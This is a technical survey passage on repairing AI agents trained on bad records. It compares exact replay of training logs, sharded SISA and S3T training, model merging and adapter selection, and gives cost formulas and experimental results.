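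To trace the wider sets, an operator has to keep old trajectories and record what came from each one. Keeping these archives is a risk, as Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* shows. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker copied stored agent sessions using an access key that Fireworks had exposed. The sessions were mostly from 2025, and Cursor had permission to use them for training. A few contained users' passwords or keys for other services. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, and then placed a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

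## Replaying the training log without the bad records

Replay can keep most of the learning that a plain rollback discards, but the operator needs an exact record of the later training. *Unlearning at Scale*, by Abdullah X, describes a system that makes this record during the original training. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the current version reports tests on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

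### What the system records

A training program usually groups records into microbatches, each small enough to fit in the GPU's memory, and adds up the gradients of several microbatches before it changes the weights. Each change is called an optimizer step, and one update of an agent can contain hundreds of them.

Before training begins, Abdullah X's system writes an execution plan. For every microbatch, the plan fixes the records and their order, a random seed, the learning rate, and the optimizer step the microbatch contributes to. It also marks the last microbatch of each step. During training, the system logs one 32-byte entry per microbatch.

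| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record tag | 8 | A short fingerprint of the record IDs, in order |
| Seed | 8 | Reproduces the random numbers |
| Learning rate | 4 | The value that the program applied |
| Optimizer step | 4 | The step to which the microbatch contributed |
| Length | 2 | The size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Whether the microbatch ended its step |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals a damaged entry |

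The record IDs don't fit in 32 bytes, so the program keeps them in a separate file. Before a replay, it checks the log against this file and rebuilds the plan.

The program resets its random number generators at the start of every microbatch. If it used one continuous stream of random numbers, leaving out a record could shift every later draw. It also stores the learning rate instead of recalculating it, because many schedules depend on the total number of steps, which removing records can change.

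### How a replay runs

Given a forget set, the system proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the earliest optimizer step that used a record from the forget set, and loads the latest full checkpoint saved before that step.
2. It copies the training data into a new store without the forget set.
3. It works through the plan from the checkpoint onwards, restoring the seed and learning rate for each microbatch and loading the records in their original order. In place of each forgotten record, it inserts a dummy text whose loss has a weight of zero.
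4. At the end of each group of microbatches, it takes an optimizer step. If the group contained nothing but dummies, it skips the step.
5. It computes a hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single bit does, of the final weights and another of the optimizer state.

The dummy passes through the model like any other text but adds nothing to the gradient. It keeps the microbatch the same shape, because the shape affects how the GPU does its arithmetic. The system must also sum the records' losses instead of averaging them. If it averaged over four records and one were removed, each of the other three would count for a third of the gradient instead of a quarter.

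The rule about skipped steps matters because the optimizer can change the weights even when the gradient is zero. AdamW, the Adam variant that Abdullah X used, still applies its running average of earlier gradients and slightly shrinks all the weights.

The optimizer state must match the clean run for the same reason. The contaminated run's averages would carry the bad records' gradients into the repaired agent's next steps. With Adam's usual settings, half of a gradient's contribution to the average of squares remains after 693 steps. A full checkpoint from before the first bad record includes averages that the replay can safely start from.

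If the checkpoint is clean and the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, the replay ends in the same state as the clean run, because both start from the same state and receive the same inputs at every microbatch. Real training software may not be this predictable, so it has to be tested.

### Tests on three models

Abdullah X ran two kinds of test. An identity replay repeated the training with nothing removed and compared the result with the original model. A deletion replay masked the removed records with dummies and compared the result with a reference run that started from the same checkpoint and masked the same records, but read from the complete data store.

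The smallest model was Pythia 160M, from an open family of research models. It trained on 20,256 passages of Wikipedia text in 1,266 optimizer steps, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. Abdullah X tested four forget sets: 20 passages from early in training (0.1%), 203 from the middle (1%), 203 from late in training (1%), and 1,013 at random (5%). Pythia 2.8B trained on the same number of passages, and its forget set was again a random 5%.

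The third model, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained for five epochs on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. The forget set contained 400 of these pairs.

Every replay was exact. At the largest size, all 2,775,208,960 stored weight values matched bit for bit, and so did the optimizer state.

The identity replays are the stronger evidence because they show that the log recorded everything needed to repeat the original run. Abdullah X points out that the deletion replay and its reference run shared most of their code, so a fault in that code could have affected both equally. Their agreement still shows that the result no longer depends on the removed text, because the replay's data store did not contain it.

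The tests give little evidence on whether a repaired model behaves better. Abdullah X scored the Llama model before and after the deletion on how strongly it favored true answers over false ones for the 400 removed questions. The two sets of scores were almost the same, and their cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average probability the model gave to the removed answers fell only from 0.168 to 0.167.

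The likely reason is that the model had learned little from TOFU. Its learning rate peaked at only $10^{-7}$, and it gave the retained answers an average probability of 0.165, compared with 0.880 for a separately trained model that comes with the benchmark. Abdullah X did not score the model before fine-tuning it, so this is a guess. An agent that has clearly learned a fault from bad records would be a much better test.

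### Several programs that all leave out the same records

The reference in these tests was a masked run, but an operator could train without the bad records in other ways. To compare them, we give the toy model two records per step. It starts at weight 0 and trains on 8 (the bad record) and 2, then on 4 and 6. The program adds the two gradients and multiplies the sum by 0.25. With an averaged loss, it multiplies the average by 0.5 instead, which gives the same update when a step has two records.

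| Program | Step 1 | Weight | Step 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bad record | 8, 2 | 2.5 | 4, 6 | 3.75 |
| Masked, summed loss | dummy, 2 | 0.5 | 4, 6 | 2.75 |
| Left out, averaged loss | 2 | 1 | 4, 6 | 3 |
| Repacked, summed loss | 2, 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.625 |

The last three programs never use the 8, and each ends at a different weight. Any of these weights could serve as the clean reference model, so an operator who promises an exact repair has to say which one the repair reproduces.

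Abdullah X compared masking with two alternatives on Pythia 160M. Filtering removes the forgotten records from their microbatches and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. Repacking closes the gaps by forming new microbatches from the remaining records. The last two columns give each result's distance from the masked run, measured across all the weights. The masked replay's own distance was zero in all four cases.

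| Forget set | Restart at step | Share of steps replayed | Filtered | Repacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early records | 0 | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203 middle records | 250 | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 late records | 750 | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 random records | 0 | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The filtered column is surprising because, with a summed loss, filtering and masking have the same gradient in exact arithmetic, since a dummy adds zero. But computers round, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. A GPU may add up a microbatch of three records in a different order from a microbatch of four, and later steps can amplify the difference.

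Rounding therefore probably explains most of the filtered distances. Filtering out 20 records left the model about as far from its masked counterpart as filtering out 1,013 did, and the distance was smaller when fewer steps remained for the difference to grow. Abdullah X uses the distances only to show that the programs differ, not to rank them.

All of these programs meet the standard of exact removal if the checkpoint is clean. Repacking is arguably closest to what would have happened if the agent's filter had caught the bad records, because the pipeline would have formed its batches without them. Masking is easier to verify, since the operator can run it twice and compare hashes.

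An operator could also fill the gaps left by removed records. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, a wrongly accepted short solution would have displaced a longer, correct one. The operator could put the correct solution in the short one's slot in the plan. Abdullah X tested only removal.

A repair does not strictly need bit-exact replay. An operator with a clean checkpoint, the later training data and a list of which records entered which step can retrain without the forget set on ordinary software. Rounding might make the resulting model slightly different each time, but the forget set would have no influence on it. Exact replay lets the operator check the repair. If replaying the full log reproduces the old model exactly, any difference after a deletion must come from the deletion. Without exact replay, rounding differences could hide the effect of a few records.

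### Time and storage

Replays that started from step 0 saved little time. For Pythia 2.8B, the original training took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136, a saving of 1.5%. For Llama, the original took 1,722 seconds and the replay took 1,715, even though the replay left out a tenth of the examples. Masking a record saves almost no computation because the dummy that replaces it still has to pass through the model.

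The log takes up very little space. The sizes in this table include both the 32-byte entries and the file of record IDs, which is much larger.

| Model | Log and record IDs | One checkpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.3 MB | 649 MB | 0.200% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 4.1 MB | 11.1 GB | 0.037% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 MB | 4.9 GB | 0.019% |

The checkpoints take up the most storage, and the table probably understates their size. The listed sizes come to four bytes per weight, which leaves no room for Adam's two running averages. Abdullah X probably measured the checkpoint from before the first step, when the averages are still empty. If the averages use the same precision as the weights, a later full checkpoint of Pythia 2.8B would take up about 33 GB.

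The operator must also keep the training data, including the good records, for as long as a replay might be necessary. A company answering a privacy request might have to delete even the list of IDs if an ID reveals whose record it was. An operator correcting an agent doesn't have that reason to delete the list.

The log can only be recorded during training. A team that discovers bad records without having kept a log may still be able to retrain from an old checkpoint, but it cannot show that the new run repeats the original in everything except the removed records.

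### How far back a replay has to start

The cost of a replay depends mainly on the position of the earliest bad record. Suppose that training consists of $T$ positions, each holding one record, and that $m$ of them hold bad records, scattered at random. The bad records divide the $T-m$ good ones into $m+1$ stretches: one before the first bad record, one after the last, and one between each neighboring pair. Some stretches may be empty. Because the placement is random, all the stretches have the same average length, $(T-m)/(m+1)$. The first bad record comes one position after the first stretch, so its average position is

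$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{T-m}{m+1} + 1 = \frac{T+1}{m+1}.$$

With a checkpoint saved immediately before position $K$, the operator has to replay the positions from $K$ to $T$. As a share of the whole run, that is on average

$$\frac{T+1-\mathbb{E}[K]}{T} = \frac{T+1}{T}\cdot\frac{m}{m+1} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

| Bad records | Expected share to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
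| 1,013 | 99.9% |

The length of the run hardly affects what share of it must be repeated. If 20 bad records are scattered over a year of training at a steady pace, the first comes about 17 days in on average, and the operator has to repeat the other 348. The operator usually has to repeat a little more than that, because the last usable checkpoint comes somewhat before the first bad record. In the test with Pythia 2.8B, the first record to be forgotten came in step 2, and the latest usable checkpoint was from step 0.

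The formula applies when training uses each record once. If the program goes through the same data $E$ times, in a new random order each time, the first bad record appears during the first pass, and the expected share of training to repeat rises to about $1 - \frac{1}{E(m+1)}$. With five passes, as in the TOFU test, a single bad record means repeating 90% of the training on average.

Removing bad records can take much less computation when they are clustered late in training. In the late 1% test, the system restarted from step 750 and repeated 40.8% of the steps. Had the same number of records been scattered at random, it would have repeated 99.5% on average. The 20 early records required a complete replay, although they made up only 0.1% of the data. *Unlearning at Scale* concludes that replay suits local, late deletions, and that large, scattered ones require almost as much work as retraining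 from the start.

When an agent learns from its own work, the replay can often start late in the training log, because a record cannot affect training before the agent has produced it. If a broken tool returns false results from Monday to Wednesday, all the bad records enter training after Monday morning. In systems that reuse old trajectories in every later round, the replay must also mask each later appearance of a bad record, but it starts no earlier. The replay must start near the beginning of the log when errors are rare but steady, as when a task checker has wrongly passed one attempt in a thousand since the agent's first day.

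Under this formula, going from one scattered bad record to two raises the expected share of the log to replay from 50% to 67%, but going from 20 to 203 adds only about four percentage points. Once a replay has to start near the beginning, removing more suspicious records adds almost no computation. An operator should therefore finish searching for bad data before starting the replay, because a second replay would take about as much computation as the first.

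*Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes a method with the same weakness as replay, Rewind-to-Delete, which also returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains on the retain set. The paper notes that the compute this method needs grows with the amount of data retained instead of the amount removed.

The replay should save new checkpoints to replace the contaminated ones saved after the first bad record. Abdullah X tested only single deletions, not a sequence of them.

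### Exact replay on other machines and on many GPUs

Abdullah X's system runs in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Its settings force PyTorch to use algorithms that always do their arithmetic in the same order. But PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a page in its documentation, does not guarantee identical results across software versions or types of hardware. To replay last year's training exactly, an operator must therefore keep the old software and have access to the same kind of GPU.

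All of Abdullah X's tests also ran on a single GPU. Production models train on many GPUs, which may combine their gradients in a different order on each run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) overcame both obstacles in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs in a way that lets anyone repeat any single training step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits.

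Gensyn wrote arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order on every kind of chip. The training data also stays in the same order, however many GPUs are used. One computer can repeat a step by processing each GPU's share of the data in turn and combining the gradients in the order the cluster used. Replaying the whole run on one computer would still be impractical, but Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so many volunteers can each check a few steps.

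This made training on the full cluster about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch. Much of the slowdown comes from making different kinds of chips produce matching results, which an operator who replays on the original type of cluster does not need. *DeepSeek-V4* reports only a minimal loss of speed from making results repeatable on the same kind of hardware. In one operation, for instance, DeepSeek's processors used to add their gradients to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Now each processor keeps its own subtotal, and the program adds the subtotals in a fixed order.

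DeepSeek wanted repeatable training mainly to find faults, such as the causes of loss spikes. *DASH* (2026), which speeds up part of this arithmetic by up to 28%, describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. Neither Gensyn nor DeepSeek tested the removal of records, but their results suggest that replay can work on more than the single GPU used in Abdullah X's experiments. A team whose training is already repeatable would mostly need to add the log and keep enough checkpoints.

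### When the agent produced the later records

The models in Abdullah X's tests did not write their own training text. If an agent like Cursor's produced the records that came after the bad ones, those records may also be contaminated, and even a bit-exact replay would still train the model on them.

Even if an operator still had all the original tasks, having the restored agent redo them would not be repeatable. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, describes a mode of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, that makes two training runs match bit for bit. The mode works when the model answers each prompt in one turn, but not for agents that use tools over several turns, because tools take a varying amount of time and this changes the order in which the model's requests reach the server. It also slows training by 10% to 30%, or by more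 with a reward model, and Hu and colleagues advise against using it in production. An operator who wants to replay an agent's training exactly therefore has to store the trajectories.

Replaying stored trajectories can also fail if the agent learned by reinforcement learning. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved all the answers that a small model produced during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then restarted from the original model and repeated the same training on the saved answers. The share of test problems that the model solved in one attempt rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100.

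The cause lies in the baseline that many of these algorithms subtract from the reward. For one problem, let $\pi$ be the model that wrote the saved answers, $\hat\pi$ the model in the replay, $r$ the reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and $p$ the share of correct answers. In the simplest version, the replay moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(r-p)\,\nabla\log\hat\pi(y)\right].$$

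If $\hat\pi$ and $\pi$ are the same model, subtracting $p$ makes no difference on average. If they differ, Sheng and colleagues show that this direction increases the quantity

$$p\left[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of the correct answers alone, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term draws the replayed model towards the correct answers. The second pushes it away from the model that wrote them, so that a small difference between the two can grow with every step.

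In this experiment, tiny numerical differences may have been enough to start the collapse. A bit-exact replay with nothing removed would avoid the collapse, since the two models would never differ. But a repair deliberately makes them differ from the first missing record onwards. Sheng and colleagues did not remove any records, so the size of the danger in a repair is unknown. They tried correcting for the difference between the models with a separate likelihood ratio for each token. With this correction, the replay stayed close to the original run until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

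They found it more stable to ignore the rewards and train the model to imitate every saved answer, right or wrong, in the original order. On four benchmarks, the result stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on average. Imitation pulls the model towards whichever version wrote the answers, so errors shrink instead of growing. Agents that learn by imitating their own successful attempts, like the planning models of Corrêa and colleagues, already train in a similar way and should not suffer the collapse.

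Imitating logged answers pulls the agent toward the version that wrote them, which is a drawback in a repair if that version was contaminated. Even a little data can transfer a lot. On a set of logic puzzles, the original model scored 71.9 percentage points below the fully trained one, and imitating only the answers from the last of the 1,000 training steps narrowed the gap to 0.9 points. If a replay trains repeatedly on even one such batch from a contaminated agent, it may bring back the agent's faults along with its skills.

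The finding could also help an operator who has no clean checkpoint. If the trajectories from just before the first bad record were kept, the operator could train the original model to imitate them and get an agent about as capable as the one that produced them. This training would not use the forget set. The weights would still differ from those of the lost checkpoint. One batch of trajectories is also not always enough. With a smaller model on school mathematics, training on the last batch left a gap of 5.2 percentage points, and Sheng and colleagues needed the last 50 batches to reduce it to 0.9.

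## Sharded training: SISA and S3T

When the first bad record comes early, replay has to repeat almost all of the training, because every later update depends on that record. Sharded training avoids this by dividing the model in advance so that each record can affect only one part. The drawback is that no part can learn from another part's data.

### How SISA works

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the best-known design, SISA, in 2019. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

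1. The operator divides the training data into $S$ shards, usually at random, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. The models exchange no gradients or weights.
3. The operator divides each shard into $R$ slices. The shard's model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on. The program saves a checkpoint before it adds each slice.
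4. In use, every model answers the same input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

To remove a bad record, the operator retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the checkpoint saved just before training on the slice that contains the record. The removal is exact in the sense that the result is equivalent to a sharded system trained without the record. That system may be weaker than a single model trained on all the good data.

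Slices save less computation than one might expect. Stage $i$ trains on $i$ slices, so the last stages take longest, and every repair includes them. If the bad record is equally likely to be in any slice, the operator has to repeat stage $i$ with probability $i/R$. The average share of the shard's training to repeat is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{R} i\cdot\frac{i}{R}}{\sum_{i=1}^{R} i} = \frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}.$$

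Even with very many slices, an average repair is only 1.5 times as fast as retraining the whole shard. The speedup is smaller if the shard contains several bad records, because retraining has to start from the slice containing the earliest one.

### How many shards the bad records reach

Sharding can save much more, depending on how widely the bad records are spread. Suppose that $m$ bad records fall at random among $S$ shards. A given record misses a given shard with probability $1-1/S$, so all $m$ records miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^m$. The expected number of shards hit is therefore

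$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^m\right).$$

With 10 shards and 5 bad records, an average of $10\,(1-0.9^5)\approx 4.1$ shards contain bad data. The operator retrains about 41% of the system, whereas replaying one undivided model would repeat 83% of its training on average.

| Bad records | Shards hit, out of 10 | Shards hit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
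| 203 | 10.0 | 87.0 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping when the number of removed records exceeds about three times the number of shards. At that point, about 95% of the shards would need retraining, according to the formula. Using more shards raises this limit but leaves each model less data to learn from.

### Measured speed and accuracy

The main tests used 20 shards with 50 slices each. The third column below comes from the formula, the others from the experiments.

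| Dataset | Records removed | Expected shards hit | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

In each case, the removed records made up about 0.003% of the data. The speed-up fell mainly because the larger datasets had more records to remove, so the removals affected more of the 20 shards. The ImageNet result is therefore the better guide for an operator who finds dozens of bad records scattered at random.

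Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. ImageNet has about 1,280 photos per category, so each of the 20 models trained on only about 64. The 19.45-point loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered 4.37 points on average. Even on the simpler tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 points.

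Starting from a pretrained model helped much more. When Bourtoule and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained model on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, dividing the data into 10 shards lowered top-1 accuracy by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. This setup is closer to fine-tuning an agent, where training on every shard can start from the same capable base model.

### S3T puts each slice in its own layers

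A SISA operator who finds a bad record has to retrain a model or, until there is time for that, go back to an earlier checkpoint of the affected shard. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) describes S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training), a method that can remove a slice without either step.

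A language model is a stack of layers, and text passes through them from bottom to top. S3T keeps SISA's shards but trains a different group of LoRA adapters in each stage, starting at the top of the stack:

1. The adapters in the top group of layers train on slice 1, with all other adapters switched off.
2. The adapters in the next group down train on slices 1 and 2, while the top group stays frozen.
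3. The process continues downwards, adding one slice at each stage.

The adapters from stage $i$ thus depend only on slices 1 to $i$. If slice 3 contains a bad record, the operator switches off the adapters from stage 3 and all later stages. The adapters from stages 1 and 2 were not trained on slice 3, so they can stay in use.

SISA needs a checkpoint for each of a shard's $L$ slices, while S3T can use the same set of adapters after any removal, which cuts storage by a factor of $L$. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained from the top down because training from the bottom up did not converge. Training each group on all the slices so far also worked better than training it on only its own slice.

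Switching off adapters removes the bad data exactly, but it also discards what the agent learned from good data. If the bad record is in slice 2 of 4, the agent loses everything it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. If it is in slice 1, none of the shard's adapters can be used.

### Training on several orderings

To reduce this loss, S3T trains several copies of each shard's adapters, each on a different ordering of the slices. The simplest method is to rotate the order, so that each slice comes first in one copy. The table shows the four cyclic orderings of four slices and which slices each copy can still use after a removal.

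| Ordering | Slice 1 is bad | Slices 1 and 2 are bad | Slices 1 and 3 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | none |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | 2 |

The operator uses whichever copy keeps the most slices. If only slice 1 is bad, the last copy keeps the other three. If slices 1 and 3 are bad, the best copy keeps only one slice, although two are sound. Some of the 24 orderings would keep both, but training all 24 would take six times as much work as training four.

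Rotation still helps considerably. If two bad records fall at random into a shard with four slices, at least two slices remain usable 25% of the time with a single ordering and 75% of the time with the four cyclic orderings. An operator who knows which slices are riskier can do better still by using an algorithm from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues that favors orderings with those slices near the end.

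The extra copies take time to train. The paper estimates training time as proportional to the amount of data times the number of layers being trained. By that estimate, one ordering of four slices takes about five eighths as long as ordinary fine-tuning, so four orderings take about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The extra copies also cancel the storage saving, since four copies of the adapters take up as much space as four SISA checkpoints of the same adapters.

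### The deletion-rate guarantee

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure the benefit by the deletion rate, the expected number of single-record removals before the system has to retrain from scratch. They assume that after each removal the operator switches off adapters in S3T or goes back to an earlier checkpoint in SISA, and retrains only when no shard has a usable model left.

With one ordering per shard, as in SISA, the system fails once a removal has hit the first slice of every shard. Suppose that $n$ of these first slices are still untouched, out of $SL$ slices altogether. A random removal hits one of them with probability $n/(SL)$, so the next hit takes $SL/n$ removals on average. Adding up these waits gives

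$$SL\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{S}\right),$$

which grows in proportion to $SL\log S$. With $B$ cyclic orderings per shard, up to $L$ different slices come first in some copy, and the system fails only when removals have hit all of them. The sum then runs to $1/(S\min(B,L))$, and the deletion rate grows in proportion to $SL\log(S\min(B,L))$. More than $L$ orderings do not raise it, because a shard has only $L$ slices that can come first.

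For five shards with four slices each, the sums give about 46 removals for SISA and 72 for S3T with four orderings. This measure suits a company that receives deletion requests one at a time. It is less useful for repairing an agent, because a system still counts as working when only one shard has any adapters left.

### How S3T performed

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested whether training in slices makes a model worse. They fine-tuned three Llama language models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers, using four slices and no shards. The table shows average scores on eight tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, or on seven of them for Llama 3 8B.

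| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After S3T's training in slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.7 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.4 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

Results were similar for smaller models, from an image classifier with 86 million parameters to RoBERTa-large, a language model that S3T fine-tuned on standard tests of language understanding. On one image dataset, training in slices beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.5 points.

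The Llama tests show that slices do little harm, but they are a weak test of removal because fine-tuning had raised the models' average scores by only about one to two and a half points. The models had little gain to lose when slices were switched off, so most of their scores hardly changed, although two of the harder tests showed a clearer drop. The image classifiers lost less than 5% of their performance. RoBERTa-large lost much more on some tasks, which the paper attributes to its weaker pretraining. An agent that gets much of its skill from fine-tuning might fare more like RoBERTa-large.

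The tests of repeated removal used image classifiers trained on five shards of four slices each. SISA had no usable model left after about 40 removals, close to the 46 that the formula predicts. S3T lasted longer and was more accurate throughout, and using four slice orderings worked almost as well as using all 24. Over 1,000 removals on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, SISA spent 2.8 times as long as S3T on switching models and retraining, and a system that retrained after every removal spent 25 times as long as S3T.

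For a 1.2 GB classifier with five shards and six slices per shard, one ordering took up only 0.21 GB of storage and could handle about 66 removals. Six orderings took up 1.26 GB, about as much as the classifier itself, and could handle about 124.

Each slice needs its own layers, which limits the number of slices in practice. On one language task, RoBERTa-large performed poorly when each slice had a single layer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, and S3T used four slices with eight layers each. An agent with a new update every five hours would fill those four slices in less than a day, unless the operator combined many updates in each slice.

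### The case against sharding large language models

Lizzo and Heck consider SISA-style training rarely practical for modern language models, because it needs a special training pipeline and much more storage. It also cannot help once a model has been trained in the ordinary way. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, add that using a sharded system takes a lot of compute, since every shard's model has to process each input. More shards reduce the compute needed for removal, but they increase the compute needed for training and use, and make the combined answers worse. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs*, object that sharding changes the model's structure.

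Voting is awkward for agents too. Image classifiers choose from the same list of categories, so their votes are easy to count. Ten language models asked to fix a bug would probably write ten different programs. They could average their probabilities for each new token, but this takes ten times the computation of a single model.

These objections are strongest for pretraining, where each shard needs a complete model. A fine-tuned agent's shards can share one frozen base model, so the operator stores only an adapter for each shard. The operator still needs a way to combine the adapters that uses little compute and doesn't lose too much skill.

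#### Merging the parts into one model

One answer is to average the weights of the shards' models, so that only one model runs. In *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025), Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues tried this with small models that recognize emotions in speech. After they removed one speaker's recordings from a four-shard system, their best model reached 75.4% accuracy with averaged weights and 72.4% with voting. A model trained on all the recordings without sharding had reached 77.7%.

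*Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models that recommend products. Its method, APA, groups training examples by meaning, balances the group sizes, trains one LoRA adapter per group and combines the adapters. Al Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that combining the adapters keeps the speed of a single model, but they criticize APA's memory use, generalization and scalability.

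*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with APA. A removed record may have influenced how the examples were grouped, so matching a system that never had the record could require regrouping the examples and redoing all the training. This matters for a strict privacy guarantee but less for correcting an agent, because moving a few good examples to another group does not teach the agent anything false.

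Kuo and colleagues merge many more parts. They give each user or document its own fine-tuned model, all starting from the same base weights $M_0$. If training on task $c$ changes the weights by $\tau_c$, the merged model is

$$\overline{M} = M_0 + \sum_c \tau_c,$$

and the operator removes task $u$ by subtracting $\tau_u$. Subtraction failed in the first section's toy example because each update depended on the one before. Here it is exact, because every change starts from the same base.

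In the toy model, the records 8, 2 and 4 each move a separate copy of the weight from 0, by +4, +1 and +2. If the operator averages these changes, the merged weight is about 2.33. Removing the bad record, 8, gives 1.5, exactly the weight the operator would have had without ever training on it. However, a single model trained on 2 and then 4 learns more, reaching 2.5, because its second update builds on the first.

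To save space, Kuo and colleagues discard the separate models after merging and recreate $\tau_u$ by retraining when they need it. The operator must therefore keep the bad data and be able to repeat the training on it bit for bit, as in exact replay.

Merging many models also causes interference. A merge of 200 models, each trained on questions about one invented author, performed no better than the base model. SIFT-Masks addresses this by drawing a random direction, up or down, for every weight before training. Each model may move a weight only in that direction or leave it unchanged, and a mask with one bit per weight records which weights it moved. When the system serves a task, it uses only the changes that the task's mask selects. With 200 authors, this method gave the correct answers an average probability of 99%.

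Each mask depends only on its own task's data, so removing one task leaves the others' masks valid. Removing 500 tasks one by one required about 250 times less retraining than training a single model again on the remaining tasks after each removal. The masks for 500 tasks take up about as much space as 16 full models. Adapters reduce this storage, and Kuo and colleagues used them to merge up to 2,500 models.

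SIFT-Masks works best when the tasks have little in common. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where different users' data is similar, it took less compute to repair than a single model trained on everything, but was less accurate. A coding agent's sessions probably resemble this case, since a lesson from one project often helps in another. SIFT-Masks also needs a mask for the task it serves. A new user has no mask and can use only the merged model, which performs much worse.

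#### Choosing which parts to use

An operator can also keep the parts separate instead of merging them. *AdapterSwap* (2024) describes a system that trains one LoRA adapter for each portion of the data and selects the relevant adapters when a request arrives. The operator can add adapters as new data comes in, and retraining the selector takes little compute.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies this approach to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its specialized sub-networks. Data owners train their experts separately, and an operator can then leave out any expert without further training. Adding the experts to one trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained with the same amount of computation and access to all the data. Each expert covered its own subject,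 an advantage that random shards would lack.

These results weaken the general claim that separate training is impractical for language models, because it can work well when the data divides naturally by subject or user. They do not solve the problem for an agent whose experience is mostly of one kind, or for one that has already learned everything in a single set of weights.

### Shards for a stream of experience

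None of these experiments used an agent that keeps learning from its own work, so the rest of this section is inferred from the methods' designs.

#### Dividing by source

An operator could give each customer, code repository or website its own shard. If one website supplies false information, all the resulting records are in that website's shard. The operator can switch off that shard's adapter immediately, without first working out which records are bad.

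Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company whose users in some countries were more likely to request deletion, and grouped the records most likely to be deleted into a few small shards. This reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy was 94.4% instead of 95.7%. An agent's operator could likewise keep data from new or unverified sources in separate small shards.

Dividing by source does not help with faults that affect every source. If a faulty program marks failed tasks as successful, the bad records will appear in all the shards. An attacker with many accounts could have the same effect.

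#### Dividing by date

Giving each month's data its own shard would limit the damage from a temporary fault, such as a tool that returned wrong results for three days in January. If the operator discovers the fault in December, only January's shard needs retraining, which is about a twelfth of the year's data. Replaying a single model from January would mean repeating nearly the whole year's training. Sharding is most useful in such cases because the amount of retraining does not grow with the age of the bad record.

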